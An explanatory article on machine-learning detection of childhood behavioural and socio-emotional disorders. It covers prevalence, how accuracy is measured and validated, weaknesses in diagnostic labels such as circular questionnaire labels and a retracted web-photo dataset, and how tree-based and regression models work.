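# AI detection of behavioural and socio-emotional disorders: accuracy, validation and risk

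## The disorders and how detection studies work

AI detection of behavioural and socio-emotional disorders uses machine-learning models to judge whether a child has autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a conduct or oppositional disorder, anxiety or depression. These models learn from examples of children whom clinicians have already assessed, instead of following rules written by a person. The information they use about each child ranges from questionnaire answers and health records to home videos, voice recordings and brain signals.

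### The disorders

Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, begins in early development. Its signs fall into two groups: difficulty with social communication and interaction, and restricted or repetitive behaviour. To be diagnosed under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, a child must meet every criterion in the first group and at least two in the second, according to the OECD's *Diagnosing autism in children and adolescents*. The manual also merged several older diagnoses, including Asperger's, into a single diagnosis that now covers very different children. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, found that about 40% of the autistic eight-year-olds whose records included information on cognitive ability had an intellectual disability.

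A child with ADHD has trouble paying attention, is unusually active and impulsive, or both. Many children without ADHD are restless too, so a diagnosis requires behaviour that is more severe than is typical for the child's age, appears in more than one setting and interferes with daily life.

Oppositional defiant disorder is a persistent pattern of anger, arguing and defiance. It usually starts before age eight and is most visible with people the child knows well. Conduct disorder is more serious. *Behavior or Conduct Problems in Children*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, includes cruelty to animals, fire-setting, stealing and running away among its examples. Some children with oppositional defiant disorder later develop conduct disorder.

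Anxiety disorders involve panic or excessive worry, and depression involves lasting low mood or loss of interest. Adults can easily miss depression in a child. According to the CDC's *Anxiety and depression in children*, a depressed child may not appear sad but may make trouble or seem unmotivated, and adults may mistake this for laziness.

Trouble concentrating is a sign of both depression and ADHD, and many children have several of these conditions at once. *Mental health multimorbidity and physical conditions in children aged 6–17 years* covers nine conditions, using a 2023 survey of US children. In that survey, 13.6% of children had ADHD, but only 2.7% had ADHD and none of the other eight conditions. For autism, the figures were 4.4% and 0.2%. Telling autistic children from children with no difficulties is therefore easier than the task clinicians face.

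### How common they are

In 2022, one in 31 eight-year-olds (32.2 per 1,000) in 16 US surveillance areas had autism. Shaw and colleagues counted a child if health or school records showed a diagnosis, a diagnostic code or special education eligibility for autism. The rate ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 at the California site, and was 3.4 times as high among boys as among girls. Robinson, Hutchins and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) Prevalence and Health Care Access, 2024* that 11.7% of US children aged 3 to 17, about 7.1 million, had a current ADHD diagnosis. The estimate is based on parents' reports of whether a doctor or other provider had told them that their child had ADHD.

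The table below adds US figures for the other disorders from CDC's *Data and Statistics on Children's Mental Health*. The worldwide estimates come from the World Health Organization fact sheets *Mental health of adolescents* (2025) and *Autism* (2025).

| Disorder | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 3.2% of 8-year-olds (2022) | about 0.8% of people of all ages (2021) |
| ADHD | 11.7% of ages 3–17 (2024) | 2.7% of ages 10–14; 2.2% of ages 15–19 |
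| Conduct and behaviour disorders | 8% of ages 3–17 (2023–2024) | conduct disorder: 3.3% of ages 10–14; 1.8% of ages 15–19 |
| Anxiety | 11% of ages 3–17 (2023–2024) | 4.1% of ages 10–14; 5.3% of ages 15–19 |
| Depression | 4% of ages 3–17 (2023–2024) | 1.3% of ages 10–14; 3.4% of ages 15–19 |

The American column counts children whom a clinician or school has identified, while the worldwide column estimates how many adolescents have the condition, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For ADHD, the American figure is about four times larger, even though it leaves out unidentified cases, and the gap is wider when only teenagers are compared. Clinicians' thresholds for diagnosis therefore probably differ considerably between countries.

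The US figures have also risen. In 2000, autism prevalence was one in 150 among eight-year-olds. The share of children aged 5 to 17 who had ever received an ADHD diagnosis rose from 9.9% in 2019 to 13.8% in 2025, according to *QuickStats* (2026), a CDC bulletin. For autism, much of the rise seems to come from better detection. Psychiatric News' *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that found a stable cumulative incidence across 12 consecutive birth cohorts. The OECD cites wider criteria, greater awareness and less stigma as reasons for the rise.

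### Diagnosis without a laboratory test

Clinicians diagnose these disorders from what parents and teachers report and from watching and talking to the child, because no blood test or brain scan can confirm any of them.

Autism assessment usually has two stages. The first is a short screening questionnaire, often given at a routine check-up. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends autism screening for every child at 18 and 24 months. The questionnaire indicates whether a specialist should take a closer look, but CDC's *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder* makes clear that this kind of tool does not provide a diagnosis. In the second stage, a specialist or team takes a developmental history from the parents, checks language and cognitive ability, and often runs the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a structured session of play and conversation that a trained examiner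 scores. Schools matter more in assessing oppositional and conduct disorders. The National Academies' *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (2015) describes teachers' reports on structured forms as often very helpful, and reports from agencies such as foster care and juvenile justice as essential.

Assessment takes skilled people a long time, which is the main argument for automating some of it. In *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, Wang, Luo and Wen (2026) describe the standard assessment as slow and dependent on highly trained professionals, and so hard to offer in primary care, in schools or where money is short. When there are more referrals than specialist appointments, families have to wait.

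The age at which a child is diagnosed with autism depends heavily on where the family lives. Shaw and colleagues found that the median age at the earliest known diagnosis was 36 months at the California site and 69.5 months in Laredo. Cost is also a barrier to care. Robinson and colleagues found that 8.3% of US children with a current ADHD diagnosis had gone without some health care they needed in the past year, compared with 3.2% of other children. Their parents were also more likely to call the costs unreasonable (31.7% against 26.9%). The study could count only families who already had a diagnosis, so these figures leave out those still trying to get one.

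Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Artificial intelligence in diagnosis of pediatric neurodevelopmental disorders*, Nieto Ramírez, Mariño Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) list subjective assessment among the difficulties of diagnosis. They hope AI will reduce variation between clinicians, but do not quantify that variation. A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses also learns their inconsistencies, so there is a stronger case that AI will make diagnosis quicker and cheaper than that it will make diagnosis more accurate.

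### Three different tasks

Researchers use the word "detection" for three jobs that involve different children.

Population screening means testing everyone in a group, such as all two-year-olds at a check-up or all pupils in a school year, to decide whom to refer to a specialist. Most of these children do not have the disorder, so even a low rate of false alarms sends many unaffected children to specialists.

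Diagnostic support starts later, with children who have already been referred. The disorder is common in this group, and the children who do not have it often have another condition, so the task is to distinguish between conditions such as autism and language delay. The OECD cites a 2016 study by Duda and colleagues that tried to distinguish autism from ADHD.

Prediction concerns a disorder that has not yet appeared. Researchers collect data and wait, sometimes for years, to learn which children develop a problem. In a similar 2020 study, included in the review by Nieto Ramírez and colleagues, He and colleagues used brain connectivity and clinical data from very preterm babies to forecast later cognitive, language and motor deficits. Some children drop out before researchers can check the forecast, a difficulty that mostly doesn't affect the other two tasks.

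### An invented study of 100 children

Suppose a clinic wants a model to support autism diagnosis and recruits 100 children aged three to five, all referred by their family doctors. Each parent answers 20 questions about behaviours such as eye contact and pretend play, and each answer is scored from 0 to 3. The resulting dataset has one row of 20 numbers for each child.

A specialist team that has not seen the questionnaires assesses all 100 children and diagnoses autism in 40 of them. The researchers will check the model's answers against the team's diagnoses, which are called the reference standard. Beside each child's row, the researchers record "autism" or "no autism", and this entry is called the label.

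The researchers choose logistic regression, one of the simplest models. It multiplies each answer *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results along with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀))

Training adjusts *b* and the weights to bring the scores close to 1 for children with the autism label and close to 0 for the rest. A deep neural network may have millions of weights and can take in raw video or sound, but it is trained in much the same way.

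The researchers use a threshold to turn each score into a decision, and they set it at 0.5 before they look at any results. The model flags children who score 0.5 or more and clears the rest.

Then comes the test. Marking the model on the children it trained on would reward it for memorising them, so the researchers use cross-validation. They divide the 100 children into five groups of 20, train on four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until every group has had its turn. Each child ends up with a score from a version of the model that never had that child's label. Counting the results gives a 2 × 2 table:

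| | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 32 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 38 |
| **Cleared** | 8 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) | 62 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The usual measures follow from it:

- Accuracy, the share of all children whom the model classified correctly, is (32 + 54) / 100 = 86%.
- Sensitivity, the share of autistic children whom it flagged, is 32 / 40 = 80%.
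- Specificity, the share of non-autistic children whom it cleared, is 54 / 60 = 90%.

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who have autism, is 32/38 here, but it would fall in a group where autism is rarer.

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. In a study by Wall and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues review, 612 of the 627 people in the main analysis had autism. A rule that flagged everybody would have been 97.6% accurate on that group, with a specificity of zero. Small groups also make estimates imprecise. The invented study's sensitivity is calculated from 40 children, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%.

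Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. If the researchers lowered it to 0.3, the model might flag 37 of the 40 autistic children and 15 of the 60 others. Sensitivity would rise to 92.5% and specificity would drop to 75%, with no change in the model.

To describe a model without committing to one threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is also the proportion of pairs, each with one autistic and one non-autistic child, in which the autistic child has the higher score. The study has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs, so if the autistic child scores higher in 2,184 of them, the AUC is 2,184 / 2,400 = 0.91. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a model with a high AUC can still perform poorly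 at the threshold a clinic uses.

Cross-validation leaves a large doubt about whether the model would work elsewhere, because all 100 children came through the same clinic, their parents filled in the same form, and one team diagnosed them. External validation addresses this doubt. Wang and colleagues define it as evaluating the model in a dataset or population independent of the data used to develop and tune it. Here, the researchers would keep the weights and threshold fixed, send the model to a hospital in another city, and draw up a new 2 × 2 table from that hospital's patients.

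### Reviews and the tools for judging studies

Hundreds of such studies exist, so most general claims about accuracy come from reviews. In a systematic review, reviewers set a question and rules in advance, search for every study that fits, and judge the quality of what they find. In a meta-analysis, they also combine the studies' numbers statistically. Wang and colleagues did both, starting with 17,387 records and keeping 26 studies. They needed a 2 × 2 table for each study, which they could rebuild if a paper gave sensitivity, specificity and the size of both groups. They left out papers that reported only accuracy or AUC, and papers that counted images or stretches of signal as if each were a separate child.

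A scoping review has the looser aim of mapping what researchers have tried. Nieto Ramírez and colleagues' scoping review covers 22 publications, including randomised trials, narrative reviews and two studies on predicting autism genes, so a single accuracy figure could not sensibly summarise them.

*Artificial intelligence support for diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders during childhood* (Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez, 2026) is an umbrella review, which is a systematic review of systematic reviews. It covers 64 reviews, including 31 on autism and 14 on ADHD. The same original study can appear in several reviews and be counted more than once. To limit this, Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez tracked the overlap and prioritised the largest and most recent meta-analyses.

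Reviewers judge quality with published checklists. Three of them apply to individual studies and assess risk of bias, meaning the chance that a study's design distorted its result. QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic accuracy and has four parts: patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. A reviewer applying it to the invented study would ask whether the clinic enrolled every referred child or picked the clear-cut cases, and whether the specialists made their diagnoses without seeing the model's scores. The reviewer also notes whether the patients, the test and the reference standard match the review's question. QUADAS-AI adapts QUADAS-2 to AI, with more emphasis on where the data came from and whether anyone validated the model externally. Wang and colleagues used a modified version of QUADAS-AI.

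PROBAST is for assessing prediction models, whether they estimate a present diagnosis or a future one. It covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and many machine-learning studies do badly on analysis. The invented study would too, because it has only 40 autistic children for 20 questions. That is two cases per weight, and an old rule of thumb calls for at least ten.

AMSTAR-2 is a 16-item checklist for assessing systematic reviews. Seven items are critical, including whether the reviewers registered a protocol beforehand and assessed risk of bias in the studies they included. A review with no critical weaknesses rates as high quality if it has at most one minor weakness, and as moderate if it has more. One critical weakness lowers the rating to low, and more than one lowers it to critically low. AMSTAR-2 was designed for reviews of treatments, so Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez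 had to adjust it for diagnostic tools and set aside one item. A poor rating reflects how the reviewers worked, and the models in the underlying studies may be better or worse than it suggests.

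## Where the diagnostic labels come from

A model can learn only what its labels record. In the invented study, "autism" meant that a specialist team had examined and diagnosed the child. In many published studies the label is weaker, such as a questionnaire score above a cut-off, a code in a medical record or a stranger's tag on a photograph. Training works the same way with all of these, and a model that reproduces bad labels perfectly still scores 100% when it is tested against those labels.

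### From expert teams to web tags

The table ranks the usual sources from strongest to weakest. The middle of the order is debatable, because a specialist clinic's diagnosis in a child's record can be better than a single test score.

| Source of the label | What "autism" means in the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Specialists weighed tests, history and their own observations | Slow and expensive, and teams work differently |
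| One instrument | The child passed the cut-off on a test such as the ADOS | Misses some children whom a team would diagnose |
| Health records | A clinician entered a diagnosis during ordinary care | Undiagnosed children count as unaffected |
| Parent report | A parent described the child's behaviour or recalled a diagnosis | Depends on what one person sees and remembers |
| Tag on a web image | Whoever collected the picture put it in the autism group | Nobody can check it |

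*Investigating the Predictive Validity of the Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* gives a typical example of an expert diagnosis. When the children were 36 months old, at least one clinical psychologist and one researcher who had been present at the assessments decided together whether each child met the DSM-5 criteria. They considered total scores, individual answers, developmental tests and their own observations. Looking beyond total scores is especially useful with very young children, because ADOS scores may vary during the first two or three years of life. According to *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (2023), experienced clinicians' overall judgement also predicts a later diagnosis more reliably than cut-off scores do.

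*Autism in Preschoolers* compares separate assessments of 34 children with their final, comprehensive diagnosis. The ADOS alone identified 60% of the children who were ultimately diagnosed with autism and wrongly flagged none of the others. The 60% is a conservative figure because the researchers counted "possible autism" as a negative result. With so few children, the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

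Health records do not identify children whose disorder has not yet been diagnosed. *Mid-childhood autism sibling recurrence in infants with a family history of autism* (2024) followed younger siblings of autistic children and diagnosed autism in 59 of them. Only 37 of these also had a diagnosis from local services. Training data based on the local records would have labelled the other 22 children as not having autism. Parents' recollections of a diagnosis, like those used for the US estimate for ADHD, also miss undiagnosed children.

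Even an expert diagnosis may not be fully independent of the tool under test. In the toddler checklist study, the diagnosing team could see the children's checklist results. *The Brief Observation of Symptoms of Autism (BOSA)* acknowledges a similar overlap for a new observation session, although the clinicians did not yet have cut-off scores for it. Such overlap somewhat inflates a tool's agreement with the diagnosis.

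### Labels computed from the model's own inputs

The overlap is complete in the best-known public autism screening datasets. Fadi Thabtah, a computer scientist, collected them through a phone app that offers short autism questionnaires, including the AQ-10, which has ten questions, each scored 0 or 1. *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017) contains the answers of 704 adults, and *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Children* (Thabtah, 2017) contains 292 records. A companion dataset covers 1,054 toddlers, whose parents answered a similar ten-item questionnaire, the Q-CHAT-10.

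For a toddler, the label comes about as follows:

1. A parent answers ten questions, such as whether the child points to share interest in something. The app turns each answer into 1 if it suggests autism and 0 if it does not.
2. The app adds up the ten numbers.
3. If the total is 4 or more, the app records "ASD traits". Otherwise it records "no ASD traits".
4. A researcher downloads the file and trains a model to predict that label from the same ten answers.

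No clinician examines the child. If a toddler scores 5 because of a hearing problem, the label is positive even if a specialist would rule out autism, and a model that flags the child is counted as correct.

The logistic regression from the invented study can solve this task exactly if each of the ten answers has a weight of 1 and the constant is −3.5. A child with a total of 4 gets a score of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62, and a child with a total of 3 gets 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags every child with a total of 4 or more and clears the rest, so accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 100%. For the adult data, the constant is −6.5.

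Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, checked this rule against the files. Using a total score of at least 4 as the cutoff reproduced the labels of all 1,054 toddlers, and using at least 7 reproduced those of all 704 adults. Cross-validation cannot expose the problem because the same rule produced the labels in every fold, and neither can a second dataset labelled by that rule.

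Ubaida and colleagues also measured how much these data had inflated one result. They audited a system that combined brain scans with the two questionnaire datasets and had a reported balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.999. Without the questionnaires, it fell to 0.637 (chance is 0.5). The system had other forms of data leakage, but the questionnaires accounted for most of the inflation.

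Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, removed the circular information in stages from a merged file of 7,129 toddlers, children, adolescents and adults. The best AUC was 1.000 with the total score included, 0.946 with the ten answers but no total, and 0.766 with only age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history. Much of the 0.766 came from distinguishing the toddler file from the other one, because 69% of the toddlers had a positive label against about 30% of the rest. Among the toddlers alone, the AUC was 0.615.

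In the larger AQ-10 file, which has 6,075 records, all 1,804 people with a positive label scored 6 or more, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label. The app probably used a different cut-off, since models given the total score reproduced the labels perfectly.

Circular labels can also mislead researchers about how common autism is. *Early Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) in Children using Machine Learning* explains that the app assigns the label from the score, then concludes from the toddler file that about 69.1% of toddlers worldwide have autism. That figure is the share of toddlers in the file who scored above 3. Parents who already had concerns were probably more likely to use the app.

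The datasets remain in use. *ASD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing AI models, draws on 4,068 records from the same app. Researchers can legitimately use these datasets to shorten a questionnaire, where the aim is to predict the full score from fewer questions, but not to show that a model detects autism.

### The face photographs on Kaggle

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, put more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces on Kaggle, a site for sharing machine-learning datasets. He labelled half of the children autistic and half not autistic. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, he said the photographs came from websites devoted to autism. Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) reports that Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, later said the pictures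 of children labelled not autistic came from across the internet.

Nobody can confirm which of the children have autism because nobody knows who they are. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, made this point to The Transmitter and called the dataset "absolute bonkers". She added that poses, expressions and lighting vary so much that they would obscure any real facial differences. If the two halves of the dataset came from different kinds of website, a network could also score well by learning differences in picture style.

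The families also probably did not agree to this use. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia told The Transmitter that putting a picture online is not consent to research. She considers the link between faces and autism a valid research question, because a fetus's face and brain develop at about the same time. Answering it would require a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, with consent and clinically confirmed diagnoses.

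A Kaggle user had raised the same concerns on the site. Piosenka replied that the pictures were public and that he was trying to help with early detection. By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the dataset for violating its terms of service, but Piosenka uploaded it to Google Drive and other people posted copies. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 images. Two copies that Springer Nature found on Kaggle disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google and Piosenka.

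By then at least 90 publications had cited some version of the dataset. Springer Nature came across it in 2025 through separate investigations of two papers. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, had reported one of them for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate AI-generated text. The publisher then searched its other publications and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It retracted the first five from 16 November 2025. For all but one of the 38, it chose to remove the work and leave only the retraction note and basic details such as the title and authors.

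Other publishers have responded unevenly:

- **IEEE**, the engineering institute, put expressions of concern on 25 articles. These warn readers but leave the article in place.
- **PLOS** retracted and removed two *PLOS One* papers in December 2025.
- **Wiley** has retracted two of its three papers. It did so in 2023, as part of an unrelated investigation.
- **Elsevier** retracted some articles. In April 2026 its journal *Heliyon* gave another an expression of concern, citing doubts about the diagnoses and the lack of information about consent.

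Medical Brief reported in March 2026 that Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions, but dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning. Frontiers had retracted a paper on diagnosing autism from children's faces in May 2023, after an expert found that its design could not support its conclusions. *Retraction* (Frontiers Editorial Office, 2023) does not name a dataset.

According to Medical Brief's summary of MedPage Today's reporting, Springer Nature said its automatic checks look for problems such as plagiarism but cannot catch a bad dataset, so editors and reviewers have to. Many of the papers appeared in computer science journals and conferences, where Kersjes thinks people may be less alert to consent and privacy than in psychiatry or paediatrics.

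### Disagreement behind careful labels

Clinicians who assess the same child carefully can still reach different diagnoses. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose ADHD in half of 100 children and agree on 80 of them. They would be expected to agree on 50 by chance alone, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

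For autism, agreement with the final diagnosis depends heavily on what is compared with it. In *Autism in Preschoolers*, kappa between a single assessment and the final diagnosis ranged from 0.28 for a developmental test to 0.44 for observation at preschool or home. In *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study*, kappa was 0.70 for a checklist filled in from the ADOS and 0.81 for one filled in from a parent interview. But the two psychologists who completed those checklists also made the final diagnosis together, which raises agreement.

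Agreement between raters varies just as much across studies of ADHD and oppositional defiant disorder. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* (2026) reports kappas of 0.44 to 0.52 for 129 preschool children. With a similar interview, *Toward a Dimensional Assessment of Externalizing Disorders in Children* reports 0.74 for any type of ADHD and 0.82 for oppositional defiant disorder. Preschoolers may be harder to judge because restlessness and defiance are common at that age.

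Agreement can be much lower in ordinary practice. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. The kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. Even a perfect model would score poorly against diagnoses this unreliable.

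Pooling data from several clinics adds another source of variation. *Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) Algorithms for Toddlers and Young Preschoolers* covers 1,104 children from ten sites. Nine sites had a psychologist on the diagnostic team, but only five had a paediatrician, and the tests also varied. "Expert diagnosis" therefore meant something slightly different at each site.

#### Parents and teachers

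Parents and teachers often describe the same child differently. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* cites a meta-analysis of 341 studies in which the average correlation between different people's reports on a child was 0.28. It was 0.30 for outward behaviour such as aggression and 0.25 for inner problems such as anxiety. A correlation of 0.28 means that one person's report accounts for about 8% of the variation in another's. For ADHD symptoms, *Mediating Factors in Within-Person Developmental Cascades of Externalising, Internalising and ADHD Symptoms* gives correlations from 0.09 to 0.52.

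*Children's Cognitive Abilities Moderate Parent/Teacher Agreement on Internalizing and Externalizing Psychopathology* (2026) reports higher correlations between parents' and teachers' ratings, 0.59 for outward behaviour and 0.39 for inner problems. The researchers used a statistical method that removes some measurement error, which probably explains part of the difference.

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences, because a child may struggle at school and cope well at home. But *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* points out that there are no agreed guidelines for combining the reports. A model trained with parents' questionnaires as labels learns to predict the parents' views, and using teachers' questionnaires for the same children could produce a rather different model.

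#### Co-occurring conditions and changing criteria

A yes-or-no autism label doesn't record a child's other conditions, so an autistic child with ADHD gets the same label as one without it. If ADHD is more common in the autism group than in the comparison group, a model can learn to treat inattention as a sign of autism. Labels from health records may make this more likely. In the sibling study, autistic children diagnosed by local services had higher inattention scores than those identified only by the researchers, though the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

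Children with ADHD may also score above the autism cut-offs, so *Parent-reported and clinician-observed autism spectrum disorder (ASD) symptoms* checked the scores of children with ADHD on two standard autism instruments and relied on a clinical team's overall judgement for the diagnosis.

Diagnoses also change over time. In *Prevalence and diagnostic stability of ADHD and ODD in Turkish children*, 89 children had ADHD in the first year, and 57 of them still had the diagnosis in the fourth. Autism is more stable as a broad category. *Autism in the Faroe Islands* found that 30 of 31 people were still on the autism spectrum after seven years, but 5 of the 15 with Asperger's no longer had that diagnosis. A model trained to separate the old subtypes would have learned distinctions that were unstable even before the DSM-5 dropped them. The Social Spectrum Study judged each child under both the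 old and the new criteria, so its labels did not depend on a single manual.

#### Children whom services miss

If services overlook some groups of children more than others, a model trained on the services' records will do the same. Suppose a region has 100 autistic boys and 100 autistic girls, and 80 of the boys and 60 of the girls have a recorded diagnosis. A model that reproduces these records perfectly misses 20 boys and 40 girls, but its sensitivity measured against the same records is 100% for both sexes.

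It is hard to tell how much of the difference in autism diagnoses between boys and girls comes from missed diagnoses. In the sibling study, boys had 2.39 times the odds of girls of being diagnosed by local services. But that comparison included siblings without autism, so it may partly reflect autism being more common in boys.

Diagnostic labels also depend on place and culture. In the US surveillance data, the typical age at diagnosis was almost three years higher in Laredo than at the California site. If researchers took labels from the records of four-year-olds, many autistic children in Laredo would count as unaffected. Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025) warn in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* that norms about eye contact, gestures and pretend play can affect how parents answer a questionnaire. A child from a minority group may therefore get the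 wrong label even when the parent answers honestly. These label errors are separate from the accuracy gaps that researchers have measured between groups.

### When imperfect labels are good enough

A label can be wrong about many individual children and still teach a model a useful pattern. Suppose the label is positive for a share *a* of children with autism and a share *b* of children without it. If a child with certain answers has a probability *p* of having autism, and the labelling errors are otherwise random, then:

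chance of a positive label = b + (a − b) × p

Suppose a child with autism has a chance *a* of a positive label, and a child without autism has a chance *b*. As long as *a* is larger than *b*, children with a higher probability of autism, *p*, are also more likely to have a positive label. With enough data, a model trained on the faulty labels will therefore rank children in the right order. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.89 for the Q-CHAT-10, which would make *a* 0.91 and *b* 0.11. A child with a 10% probability of autism would then have a 19% chance of a positive label, and a child with a 60% probability would have a 59% chance. Because the chance of a positive label can differ from the probability of autism, researchers would still need carefully diagnosed children to choose a threshold.

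This argument fails when the errors depend on the model's inputs. If the label misses girls more often than boys, the model learns to rank girls too low, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. The argument also fails for labels computed from a questionnaire, because the answers determine the errors. The model can do little more than copy the questionnaire, though a copy of a good questionnaire may still be useful for screening.

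Sollis and colleagues tested how well models trained on questionnaire-based labels could identify toddlers whom specialists had diagnosed with autism. They trained one model on Thabtah's toddler data and another on data from 506 toddlers in Saudi Arabia, both with labels computed from Q-CHAT-10 scores. Each model used only four of the ten questions. The first model had an AUC of 0.96 on the Saudi data, which had been labelled using the same rule. On data from 252 Polish toddlers, 135 of whom had an autism diagnosis from specialists, the two models had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87, compared with 0.91 for a four-question model trained and cross-validated on the Polish diagnoses.

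So models trained without clinical diagnoses could still detect diagnosed autism, with some loss of accuracy. Choosing a threshold was harder. At 0.3, the model trained on Thabtah's data had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 50%, while the Saudi model had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 80%. The Polish comparison group consisted of typically developing toddlers, which made the task easier than it is for clinicians.

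Labels that take little effort to obtain are therefore much easier to defend for training than for testing. *Machine learning approach for early detection of autism* (2017) describes a study that used separate sources for training and testing. The researchers trained their models on score sheets from the ADOS and a standard parent interview, collected from several research archives. The archives contained few children without autism, so the researchers added interviews about children at low risk. They then tested the models on 230 children who had come to three US autism centres, including children with developmental conditions other than autism.

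## Detection from questionnaires, health records and text

Questionnaire answers and health records suit machine learning because most of the data are already numbers or categories. Free text needs an extra step to turn words into numbers. Researchers then mostly use decision trees, logistic regression or ensembles, which combine many trees.

### From answers to a score

A decision tree sorts children by one question at a time. Suppose the researchers in the invented study of 100 children use only two of their 20 questions, on pretend play and eye contact, with higher scores meaning more difficulty. The tree first separates the children who score 2 or 3 for pretend play from the rest. It then splits that group by eye contact:

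| Answers | Children | With autism | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend play 2–3, eye contact 2–3 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Pretend play 2–3, eye contact 0–1 | 15 | 7 | 0.47 |
| Pretend play 0–1 | 55 | 6 | 0.11 |

A new child gets the score of the group that matches their answers. With the threshold at 0.5, the tree flags only the first group, so its sensitivity is 27/40 = 67.5% and its specificity is 57/60 = 95%. At 0.4, it would also flag the second group, and sensitivity would be 85% and specificity 82%.

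To choose a split, the training program tries every question and cut-off and keeps the combination that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of a group with autism. It is 0 when all the children have the same label and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. It is 0.48 for all 100 children, and the split on pretend play lowers it to an average of 0.27 across the two groups, weighted by their size. Researchers limit the tree's depth because the program could otherwise go on splitting until every child had a separate group, and the tree would then have memorised the data.

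Logistic regression uses all the answers at once. The total in its formula is the log-odds of autism, which the formula then converts to a score between 0 and 1. If the weight for eye contact is 0.7, each extra point on that question adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds whatever the child's other answers are. In the tree above, by contrast, eye contact matters only for children who have difficulty with pretend play. Trees can capture such combinations, but a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree.

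Ensembles, which combine many trees, are steadier than a single tree. A random forest averages the scores of hundreds of trees, each trained on a random sample of the children and questions. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the invented study, a boosted model might start by giving every child a score of 0.40, the overall share with autism. That is 0.50 too low for the first group in the table and 0.29 too high for the last. A tree is then fitted to these errors, and adding a tenth of its correction raises the first group's score to 0.45 and lowers the last group's to 0.37. The next tree is fitted to the errors that remain. After hundreds of steps the model may be very accurate, but nobody can read it as they could a single tree. Researchers often use a tool called SHAP to estimate how much each answer raised or lowered a child's score.

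### Shortening the ADOS

The best-known early work aimed to shorten the ADOS. A full session takes 60 to 90 minutes, including scoring. Module 1, for children with little or no speech, has ten activities and 29 items for the examiner to score. A fixed formula adds up the scores from about half of the items and gives one of three results: autism, autism spectrum (a milder category) or non-spectrum.

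In 2012 Dennis Wall and colleagues looked for a model that could reach the same result as the ADOS from fewer items. They tried 16 tree-based methods on archived score sheets and chose an alternating decision tree, in which each rule adds to or subtracts from a running total. It used eight items, including eye contact, social smile and imaginative play, and matched the ADOS result for every child in cross-validation. On score sheets from other archives, it correctly classified 99.7% of the autistic children. Those archives contained nobody without autism, so the researchers simulated 1,000 non-spectrum children by drawing scores at random from the few in the training data, and the tree classified 94% of the simulated children as non-spectrum.

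The main sample had 612 autistic children and 15 others, so always answering "autism" would have been 97.6% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%, no better than guessing.

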